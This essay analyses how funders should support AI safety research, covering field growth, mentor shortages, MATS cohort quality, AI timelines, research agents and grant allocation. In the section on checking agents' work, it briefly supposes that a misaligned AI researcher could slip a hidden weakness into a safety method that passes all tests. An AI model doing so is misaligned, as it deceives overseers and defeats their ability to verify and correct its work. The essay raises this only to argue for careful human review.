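A growing field may also get less from each new person because the most able people joined first. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of workers in research tripled. They inferred ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin of the profession are less able than average.

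Tripling the number of researchers while halving their average ability would raise their combined ability by only about half. If the original third stayed as able as before, the new researchers would be only about a quarter as able on average. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Ekerdt and Wu's work as evidence that about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect is really a decline in ability. But their model has no duplication parameter, and they use the decline to argue that economists have exaggerated how fast ideas are getting harder to find.

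Alignment may not suffer such a decline. Ekerdt and Wu trace the fall mainly to the expansion of college education, which brought in a large part of the population. AI safety has about 1,100 people, so recruiters can still look for exceptional candidates among the many who have never considered the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS makes this argument, and adds that growth would increase the field's total impact even if average quality fell. For example, if the field doubled and average quality fell by a fifth, total output would still rise by 60%, provided the newcomers didn't make the existing researchers less productive.

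### Keeping up with everyone else

Newcomers can slow other researchers down by giving them more to read. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) built a simple mathematical model of this in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*. Each researcher has a level of knowledge. At random moments, on average once per period, a researcher either raises that level by one step or catches up with someone who knows more.

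In the most favourable version, everyone can see who is ahead, so only the people at the front try something new. With *N* researchers, knowledge then advances by about √(2*N*/π) steps per period. Growing the field from 100 researchers to 400 doubles progress from about 8 steps per period to 16, but halves the share of actions spent on new work from 8% to 4%. The remaining actions go to catching up.

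Nunn and colleagues also analysed a version in which nobody knows who is ahead and each researcher learns from a colleague chosen at random. Their formulas imply that two researchers who divide their time well advance by 1.06 steps per period, and that no community, however large, can exceed 1.44. The best share of time to spend on catching up rises from about 5% for two people to 28% for a very large community.

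These results depend on everyone working on the same problem. If four groups of a hundred worked on separate problems, each group would advance 8 steps, for a total of 32 instead of 16. That favours spreading new people over several research directions, provided the directions are about equally valuable. The difference between the two versions of the model also suggests that a good survey of recent results can be worth more than another paper, because it shows people how far the field has advanced.

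### When attention stays on old papers

Researchers in large fields can't read everything, so they tend to choose work that is already famous. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When researchers in electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share of the least-cited half had fallen from 44% to just over 20%.

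The list of leading papers also changes less in large fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year. They predict that the correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. First, overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by how it relates to papers they know, so authors present their work as an extension of something famous. Second, new ideas compete with each other. In a small field, a good idea can spread from one group of readers to the next over several years, but in a large one, other new papers draw those readers away before it has spread.

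To measure originality, Chu and Evans counted a paper as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. The table shows the shares they estimated and, in brackets, the number of papers each share implies.

| Papers published in a year | Disruptive papers | Papers in the most disruptive 5% across all fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% (490) | 8.8% (88) |
| 10,000 | 27% (2,700) | 3.6% (360) |
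| 100,000 | 13% (13,000) | 0.6% (600) |

As a field grows, highly disruptive papers become a much smaller share of the total, but their number still rises. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of papers grows in proportion to the number of researchers, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.4.

This evidence is weaker than the number of citations behind it suggests. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered even after they allowed for the passage of time, but they say they can't rule out other causes. The disruption measure is also questionable. A paper with a long reference list can score lower simply because later authors have more chances to cite something on the list.

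AI safety is probably near the small end of the range, with the roughly 1,000 conference papers counted earlier for 2026. But people who read them also have to follow the rest of machine learning, which is far larger, so the field may already have some of a large field's problems. Chu and Evans would like universities to reward fewer, deeper papers, and prominent journals to reserve space for work that builds less on famous papers. A safety funder could do something similar by asking applicants for their two best pieces of work instead of a full publication list.

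### The shortage of supervisors

Alignment organisations worry more about supervision than about reading. MATS conducted 23 interviews in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior people who can supervise and mentor others is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Even a well-funded organisation can take on only a few junior researchers per senior one before the quality of the work falls.

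Many organisations therefore hire only people who need almost no supervision. This makes sense for each organisation, but it leaves promising beginners with nowhere to learn, so new supervisors develop slowly. Some large organisations did have the capacity to supervise more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

One person conducted all the interviews, and MATS describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also benefits when funders believe that talent is scarce. But the finding that supervisors are in short supply is more credible because it is awkward for a programme that mostly produces junior researchers.

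Kidd's growth figures are consistent with a bottleneck of some kind. He wrote in November 2025 that applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing by only 25%, close to the 26% that McAleese's headcounts imply. After three years at those rates, there would be almost six times as many applications and about twice as many researchers. Many of the extra applicants may be unsuitable, so the gap does not measure how many good researchers the field is turning away.

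Applications from would-be mentors were growing even faster, by 2.2 times a year. MATS accepted only 27% of them for its winter 2026 programme, down from 100% in summer 2022. Many people are therefore willing to supervise, but MATS may consider most of them unsuitable, or it may have more good applicants than it can afford to support. A funder should find out which, because money would fix the second problem quickly but not the first.

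If good supervisors are scarce, senior and junior researchers are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a senior researcher produces 3 units of work and can supervise four juniors. A junior produces 1 unit with supervision and 0.2 without it.

| Senior researchers | Junior researchers | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 10 | 60 | 74 |
| 15 | 40 | 85 |
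| 15 | 60 | 105 |

Adding twenty juniors alone raises output by 4 units, and adding five seniors alone raises it by 15. Adding both raises it by 35, because the new seniors supervise the new juniors. In this situation, whether seniors or juniors are worth more depends on how many of each the field already has, so the answer changes as the funder spends.

Beginners need experienced researchers to supervise them, which also makes the choice between funding a few people and funding many less stark. A large grant to a leading researcher who supervises nobody trains no beginners, and a hundred grants to unsupervised beginners may produce little. A funder can support a few experienced people on the condition that they take on juniors, although some excellent researchers are poor mentors and would do better working alone.

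### How quickly can a field pass on what it knows?

Supervisors also teach newcomers things that nobody has written down, such as which ideas failed and why people worry about certain risks. If newcomers arrive faster than experienced people can teach them, they learn mainly from each other. Internet users call this "Eternal September". New students arrived on the discussion network Usenet every September and learned its customs within weeks, until commercial providers began connecting new users all year round and the older members could no longer teach them all.

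If a field grows 25% a year and nobody leaves, 36% of its members have been in it for less than two years. Kidd has discussed making the AI safety field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Tenfold growth in that time would require 33% a year and raise the share of these newcomers to 44%. Hundredfold growth would require 78% a year and raise it to 68%.

The speed of training limits how fast the field can grow without such dilution. If each senior researcher trains four juniors at a time, training takes four years, and one junior in four becomes a senior researcher, the number of senior researchers doubles every four years. That is growth of 19% a year, which is slower than the field is growing now. A shorter training period or fewer dropouts would raise the limit.

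Kidd says he doesn't really understand the fear of diluting the field. He argues that funders and programmes can keep high standards for grants and places, that forums can moderate weak posts, and that funders can slow the field's growth later if they need to. These are good answers to the worry that weak researchers will get money or attention, but they don't address the worry about teaching, because even excellent newcomers need someone to tell them what the field has already tried.

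### Have MATS cohorts improved?

People who know MATS well disagree about whether growth has already weakened it. In November 2025, Kidd wrote that the admission bar had risen with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that the quality of the median participant had very obviously fallen over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a programme, half of the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

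Kidd pointed out that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application). He also said mentors' ratings, coding-test scores and the jobs alumni got had all improved.

The acceptance rate is poor evidence of the cohort's quality. If a thousand more unqualified people apply, the rate falls but the cohort stays the same. Habryka thought the lower rate even fitted his own account, because as more people compete for places, more of them shape their applications to the selection criteria. The criteria then become less informative about anything they don't measure directly.

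Mentors' ratings and coding scores are better evidence, but only of technical ability. Habryka guessed that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill and MATS had become good at finding it. Kidd said this was basically correct and saw it as an advantage. He disputed the claim that half the participants couldn't explain the risk, but he would bet that fellows now spend far more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than they did three years earlier. He also thought the share of strong Connectors (people who start new research agendas) had fallen, although their number had probably risen as cohorts grew.

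Both men can be right, because fellows may have become better at carrying out machine-learning research while the typical fellow understands less about why the research matters. Kidd thinks people can pick up strategy and research taste on the job, and says most of the technical mentors Habryka rates highly seem to agree. Habryka accepts that people often can, but he is very pessimistic about recruiting those who don't seem to care deeply about the risk.

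A participant in both the fourth cohort, in 2023, and the eighth, in 2025, gave a more mixed account and guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The later cohort had fewer very impressive people, but also fewer very incompetent ones. Some of its members had hardly thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. In an informal poll, a significant minority of the cohort said they had preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on the subject.

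If that memory is accurate, the weakest MATS participants are better than they used to be and the strongest are worse. That would be a bad change for a programme that expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people. But this is one person's impression of two groups, and the difference may have little to do with how MATS selects participants. Another commenter suggested that people who had been interested in AI safety for years applied to the earliest programmes, so later ones had to recruit people with less background.

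MATS could resolve part of the dispute with data it may already have. Habryka asked for ratings broken down by mentor, which would show whether the same mentors now think more highly of their fellows. Mentors also rate each fellow's knowledge of AI safety, so MATS could compare those ratings separately from ratings of research execution. It could also ask every cohort to explain the main risks in writing and have someone grade the answers without knowing which year they came from.

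### Recruits who make AI more capable

A training programme does harm if people use the skills and contacts it gives them to build more powerful AI. Kidd says that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs (making AI systems more powerful) by 8 to 1. The share working on capabilities was lower in the 2024 alumni survey, at one of 72 respondents, but people who had left safety had less reason to answer it.

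With eight safety recruits for every capabilities recruit, the programme does more harm than good only if one capabilities recruit does more damage than eight safety recruits can offset. Kidd thinks it would take about 100 new capabilities researchers to cancel the benefit of one new safety researcher, though he doesn't consider 10 unreasonable. He thinks this mainly because far fewer people work on safety, so each newcomer makes a larger difference there.

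A rough calculation gives a result close to his lower figure. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and dangerous systems are ten years away. One more safety researcher adds ten years of safety work. With a λ of 0.75, one more capabilities researcher speeds up AI progress by 0.0075%, which brings dangerous systems about 6.6 hours closer. Each of the 1,000 safety researchers loses that time, a total of 0.75 years of work, so about 13 capabilities recruits cancel out one safety recruit. The figure would be lower if governments and companies also needed those hours to prepare, and higher if later safety research benefited from having better AI models to study.

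The 8 to 1 ratio describes where alumni work, not MATS's effect on where they work. Suppose 80 alumni have safety jobs and ten have capabilities jobs, but only eight of the safety group and five of the capabilities group are in those jobs because of the programme. The relevant ratio is then 8 to 5. This is still clearly favourable if it takes 13 capabilities recruits to cancel one safety recruit, but it leaves much less room for error than 8 to 1.

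Job titles also don't show the full effect of the field's growth. A safety researcher at an AI company may make its models more reliable and therefore easier to sell, as the developers of RLHF did. One critic of field-building worries that such work solves today's alignment problems well enough for companies to keep building stronger systems, without solving the problems those systems will bring. Habryka is suspicious of programmes that mostly send recruits to organisations with an incentive to build more powerful AI, and more hopeful about those that put people in positions to help others understand what is happening.

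Programmes meant to bring people into safety research can backfire. A former recruiter for MIRI helped with such workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant he most obviously influenced seemed uninterested at first, then decided to work on AI safety, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm. But he warns that recruiters can redirect someone's career with a short conversation while knowing very little about what that person will do next.

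The largest potential harm from field-building is that people it interests in AI risk go on to found AI companies. Another commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in AI's risks. If those companies count, the commenter said, field-building has probably done far more harm than good so far, though it isn't clear that they should count. Habryka found that conclusion plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it with the rest of the movement, including a long public record of taking the danger seriously before most people did.

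A defender of field-building agreed and doubted that the companies' founders had sped up AI much. The defender thought that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and little extra time. They also expected new programmes to speed up AI much less than the early ones might have, because so many people and so much money are now in AI for other reasons.

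Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without those companies, so the argument about the past will probably remain unsettled. But it shows a weakness in the 8 to 1 ratio, which counts a company's founder and its newest engineer as one capabilities job each. Harm can be as unequal as benefit, and one founder could do more of it than many ordinary recruits. So a funder should look much more closely at a programme that helps people start AI companies than at one that teaches them to run safety experiments, even if both report the same ratio.

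## How do short timelines and AI research tools change the choice?

Short timelines, meaning forecasts that AI systems will soon do most research, weaken the case for training beginners and strengthen the case for paying people who already do good work. AI research tools also strengthen the case for funding experts if experts are the main people they help, but they favor training if they let beginners contribute sooner. Forecasters disagree about the timing, and there is little evidence on how much the tools help beginners.

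### How long training takes to pay back

Suppose a newcomer needs two years to become productive and then works as well as an established researcher. If human research matters for ten more years, training yields eight years of work, or 80% of what the established researcher does in that time. If it matters for only three, training yields one year, or 33%. The general formula for the newcomer's relative contribution is

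1 − *D*/*T*

where *D* is the number of years of training and *T* is the number of years for which human research still matters.

| Training time | Research matters for 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 83% | 90% | 95% |
| 1 year | 50% | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 years | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 years | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Short timelines therefore reduce the value of long training, such as a PhD, far more than that of a six-month fellowship. The table slightly understates how much research newcomers produce, because many do some while they train.

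The same problem affects the multiplier argument for training programmes. The earlier MATS example assumed that each fellow who stayed in the field would have five productive years. On that assumption, spending $1 million on training beat direct funding if at least 7% of those fellows would otherwise have worked outside the field. With one productive year each, the break-even share rises to 33%. BlueDot's estimate for its own course is 19%, which is between the two.

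Helping people start sooner loses much less of its value when timelines are short. In the same example, getting 18 fellows started six months earlier adds nine years of work whether research matters for three years or for ten. A funder with short timelines should therefore care less about whether a programme creates new researchers and more about how quickly it gets people working.

A funder that is unsure about timelines should average the years of work, not the percentages. If three years and ten years are equally likely, a newcomer who needs two years of training would work for 4.5 years on average and an established researcher for 6.5, so the newcomer's expected work is 69% of the established researcher's. That falls to 58% if a year of research is worth three times as much when only three years remain, which could be true if fewer people will have worked on the problem by then.

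Short timelines also make a funder spend faster, which brings diminishing returns sooner. If a group gets $30 million over three years instead of ten, its annual budget rises from $3 million to $10 million. Under the square-root rule, an extra dollar then has 55% as much effect as before. This drop offsets part of the shift towards established researchers.

### When might AI replace human researchers?

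In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, someone who starts two years of training now will finish too late to do much research.

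The AI Futures Project's methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A funder who followed every update would change strategy several times during one student's PhD.

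The biggest influence on the November forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

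The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

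Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later grew more sceptical. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that evidence about automating AI research is of little use for judging other kinds of work, where progress may depend on data that AI companies can't easily collect.

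Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers as productive as some of them report. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing power to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30%, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But the question compared OpenAI's newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answers understate the total benefit.

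Most people who expected slow AI progress have been wrong so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

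This record is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but it is weaker evidence about alignment research. Mathematics problems have clear answers, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks that do too, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what counts as success. Human judgement could therefore remain useful in alignment for longer than in mathematics or programming.

### Who benefits most from AI tools?

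The organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They expect to value research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems more. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams are moving towards using agents that build entire features without help.

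According to the interviewees, senior engineers use these tools far better than junior ones. A senior engineer notices when code is badly designed and tells the AI how to fix it. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. These are only employers' impressions, but if they are right, AI widens the gap between experts and beginners, and a beginner's work may lose its value sooner. For instance, if junior research matters for three more years and senior research for five, a newcomer who first needs two years of training contributes only 20% as much as an established researcher. If both matter for five years, the newcomer contributes 60% as much.

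On the opposing view, AI tools shorten training by answering beginners' questions and writing code they can't yet write. One commenter on Bergal's essay in favour of field-building argued that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to be useful, especially when models can fill gaps in their knowledge. A defender of field-building added that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved.

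If AI tools cut training from two years to six months, a newcomer contributes 83% as much as an established researcher even when research matters for only three years, slightly more than the 80% in the ten-year case with two years of training. But if the same tools also double the expert's output and raise the newcomer's by only a fifth, the figure falls to 50%. The choice therefore depends on both how much faster newcomers learn and how much more the tools help experts.

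Experiments with programmers don't settle this. In early 2025, experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19% longer when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They may have gained little because they already knew what to do. A follow-up in early 2026 found some evidence of a speed-up. However, the experimenters had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and they could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once. Neither experiment compared experts with beginners, and the tools have improved since.

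### Computing power in place of people

AI systems can already do part of a junior researcher's job. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it could also work on alignment. For now, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing.

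OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). This figure describes AI research in general, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment, where specifying the task is often the hardest part.

If agents can run the experiments, a funder might hire fewer people and buy more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

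labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Researchers and computing power are of little use without each other, because researchers come up with the ideas and need computing power to test them.

The next table applies this model to a $1 million budget, assuming each researcher costs $300,000 a year. One researcher is senior, and the others are juniors who are 70% as productive. In the last column, agents triple the senior researcher's output and raise the juniors' by half. The first row is set to 100 in both columns. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the agents.

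| How the funder spends $1 million | Output without agents | Output with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Three researchers and $100,000 of computing | 100 | 100 |
| Two researchers and $400,000 of computing | 154 | 164 |
| The senior researcher alone and $700,000 of computing | 148 | 179 |

Without agents, two researchers do slightly better than one. With agents, the senior researcher alone is the best choice, but only because agents help her more than they help her junior colleague. If agents tripled everyone's output, two researchers would still be better. Greenblatt's model describes software progress at AI companies, and the right balance for alignment could be quite different. Theoretical work, for instance, may need hardly any experiments.

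A funder who thinks alignment needs many independent ideas could back more of them by paying for computing power. Until now, a Connector has usually needed a team to carry out a new research agenda, and a ten-person team costs about $3 million a year. If AI agents let two people do the same work with $400,000 of computing, each agenda would cost about $1 million a year, and the same money would pay for three.

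### Who checks the agents' work?

Agents can produce research faster than people can check it. Suppose checking a day of an agent's work takes one hour. A researcher whose agents do three days of work each day spends three hours a day checking. If the agents do thirty days of work each day, checking takes thirty hours a day, which is full-time work for nearly four people.

People already put a good deal of effort into checking and revising AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. OpenAI ran the study, and it covered ordinary science rather than alignment research, but it suggests that checking is hardest to hand over to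 beginners.

Several ordinary reviewers can do better than one excellent reviewer. If five people each have a 50% chance of spotting a flaw and their mistakes are independent, they all miss it about 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single expert who has a 90% chance of spotting it. But if all five accept an AI's explanation of its own work, they may all miss the same flaw. Funders who pay for checking should therefore look for reviewers with different training and methods, and give them time to repeat important experiments.

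Careful checking matters especially in alignment, because the AI system doing the research may be misaligned. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and warn that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely dangerous. If such a system proposed a safety method with a hidden weakness, the method might pass every test the developers had thought of. Funders may therefore have to spend some of what they save on junior researchers to pay people who look for such weaknesses.

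### Should funders already recruit fewer beginners?

One commenter on Bergal's essay would already give lower priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. The commenter guessed that about half of the people who start working seriously on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability, and expected AI to surpass top experts at nearly everything in 2028. The commenter added that another agent could soon replace a person who manages AI agents without knowing much about AI safety.

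Another commenter replied that people in the field make very little of their impact through research. This commenter thought they make most of it by helping others understand AI, what is at stake and how to reduce the risk, and said they can also build tools that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. The first commenter agreed that the case for cutting recruitment is much weaker for policy and communications, but warned that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators.

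The payback formula still applies to these other roles, but with different numbers. An official who already understands how a government works may need only a few months to learn enough about AI to be useful, and governments may still need that person's advice after AI has overtaken human researchers. A beginner who wants to run routine experiments needs longer training for a job that agents may soon take over. Short timelines are therefore a better reason to change whom funders recruit than to stop recruiting.

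A defender of field-building accepted that short timelines weaken the case for programmes for high-school students, who need the longest before they can contribute. Another commenter thought funders should expand recruitment now, because donations from Anthropic's staff may soon leave the field with more money than good people to fund. Recruiting and training people takes time, so a funder who waits for the money to arrive could have too few researchers to fund in the years when their work matters most.

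## Where should the next dollar go?

The next dollar should go where it would add the most, which is often not to the funder's most successful grantee. As a funder spends more, it works down its list of opportunities, so the next one is usually worse than those it has already funded. Staff time matters too, because someone has to find and assess each grant.

### What extra money would buy

The most detailed public examples come from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023) lists fictional grants, modelled on real applications, that the fund would add as its budget grew. Fund managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund paid for those whose average score passed a threshold.

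| Budget for six months | Threshold | A grant the fund would add at this budget |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | no figure | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study how AI models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine-learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $10,000 for a workshop on project management |
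| $10 million | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think especially useful |

The threshold, or funding bar, falls as the budget grows because the fund has already paid for the applications with higher scores. It also depends on who applies. The fund's threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, then rose to 2.9 because donations had fallen and applications had become better and more numerous.

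One of the fund's early successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. According to *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 over the next two years. But a donation made in 2023 because of that success would have gone to projects the fund would otherwise have narrowly rejected, since it would have supported anyone as promising as Miles anyway.

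In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another list, of fictionalised grants that it had narrowly accepted or refused. They ranged from $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to do interpretability research at weekends to $175,000 for three years of a PhD. Grants of such different sizes can be equally close to the bar because the fund judges them by value per dollar, so a more expensive project has to achieve more.

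The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) says that about $2.8 million of the fund's remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds runs the successor and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. The old thresholds date from when the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, so they are a poor guide to what an extra dollar would buy in 2026.

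A funder that can save money also has to compare today's grants with those it could make later. If large donations are about to arrive, the standard for funding will probably fall, and a project that narrowly misses it today may be better than the ones the funder will support in two years. For this reason, EA Funds argues for spending more on new AI safety organisations now, because they need time to grow before they can use large grants. It points out that Coefficient Giving has raised its 2026 support for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects more donations.

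### How to divide a budget

If the next dollar would achieve 3 units at one group and 2 at another, moving a dollar from the second to the first gains 1 unit. With diminishing returns, each move narrows the gap. Moving money stops helping once the last dollar achieves the same amount at every group.

Under the formula used earlier, a grantee of quality *v* who receives funding *F* produces *v* × *F*^α. The next dollar then adds

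α × *v* × *F*^(α − 1)

Setting this equal to the same value for every grantee gives the best division of the budget:

*F* is proportional to *v*^(1/(1 − α))

The common value is the funding bar. If α is 0.5, each grant should be proportional to the square of the grantee's quality, so someone twice as good should get four times as much money. Since nobody knows quality beforehand, the funder has to use expected quality.

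The next table applies the rule to one standout and fifty median candidates. The standout is at the 99th percentile of the funder's ranking, and σ is 1.5. As calculated earlier, the standout should be 5.7 times as good as a median candidate if the ranking correlates with quality at 0.5, and 33 times as good if the ranking is perfect.

| α | Standout's share if 5.7 times as good | Standout's share if 33 times as good |
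|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 96% | over 99.9% |

These illustrations use assumed inputs and are not estimates for alignment. The results depend heavily on α, and studies of other sciences found a wide range of values for it. If α is 0.5, a funder with $10 million and the imperfect ranking would be justified in giving the standout about $4 million and the others about $120,000 each. With the perfect ranking, those amounts become $9.6 million and about $9,000 each.

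Getting the division roughly right is often enough. If α is 0.5 and the standout is 5.7 times as good as the others, dividing the money equally among all 51 people produces 14% less than the best division, and giving it all to the standout produces 37% less. If the standout is 33 times as good, equal division produces 66% less than the best division, and giving it all to the standout produces only 2% less. A funder who divides the money as if the standout were 33 times as good, when the true figure is 5.7, loses 22% of what the best division would produce. The opposite mistake loses the same share.

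If α is 0.5 and the candidates stay the same, the formula implies that a funder that quadruples its budget halves the value of its last dollar. If it also finds four times as many equally good candidates, the value of its last dollar does not fall. Recruiting researchers can therefore raise the value of later grants, as long as the new people are good enough.

One participant in a 2023 discussion of alignment funding thought that a very low bar for funding could do lasting damage. The participant expected that if a government suddenly spent $100 billion on alignment, researchers with useless projects would become the large majority, set the field's standards and eventually decide who gets money. The formula leaves out this danger because it treats a grant to a weak project as a small gain that has no effect on anyone else.

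### When is a grant too small to assess?

A funder has to spend staff time on an application whether it asks for $5,000 or $5 million. If the cost of finding and assessing one grant is *c*, the grant is worth making only if it is larger than

*c* × α/(1 − α)

The average dollar of a grant achieves 1/α times as much as its last dollar. This extra value has to cover the cost of assessing the grant, and a small grant produces little of it.

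The cost of finding a grant includes reviewing the applications the funder turns down. In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 263 of 878 applications, or 30%. If each application took $3,000 of staff time, finding one grant would cost $10,000. With an α of 0.5, the smallest grant worth making would then be $10,000, which rules out the $9,000 grants in the example above. With an α of 0.75, it would be $30,000.

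Applicants bear 85% of the cost of competitive funding, according to an Australian estimate cited in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Studies in several sciences found that one proposal takes 25 to 50 days to write. If a funder accepts one proposal in ten, researchers spend 250 to 500 days writing for each award. A funder that considers only its own staff costs will therefore ask for applications that are much too long.

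### Is the limit money or staff?

In July 2023, Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had told him for years that they had more money than promising projects, but that this had reversed within a month or two. His evidence was mostly word of mouth. He concluded that grants for training and recruiting junior people now made much less sense.

Coefficient Giving now reports that it is short of the staff time and judgement needed to find and assess grants. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The foundation had extended its application deadline because too few people applied, and it often hires fewer grantmakers than it planned.

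Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that there are 30 to 60 full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide. If they direct $1 billion a year, that is $17 million to $33 million each, which fits Muehlhauser's estimate. In two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have qualified for funding wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them. Both men were encouraging people to become grantmakers, but Hazell describes specific losses as well as a general need.

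A shortage of staff pushes funders toward fewer, larger grants. Someone with 2,000 working hours to direct $30 million could make 600 grants of $50,000, with just over three hours for each, or 30 grants of $1 million, with about 67 hours for each. A busy grantmaker therefore has a good reason to prefer one large grant to twenty small ones, even if the small ones would do more good per dollar.

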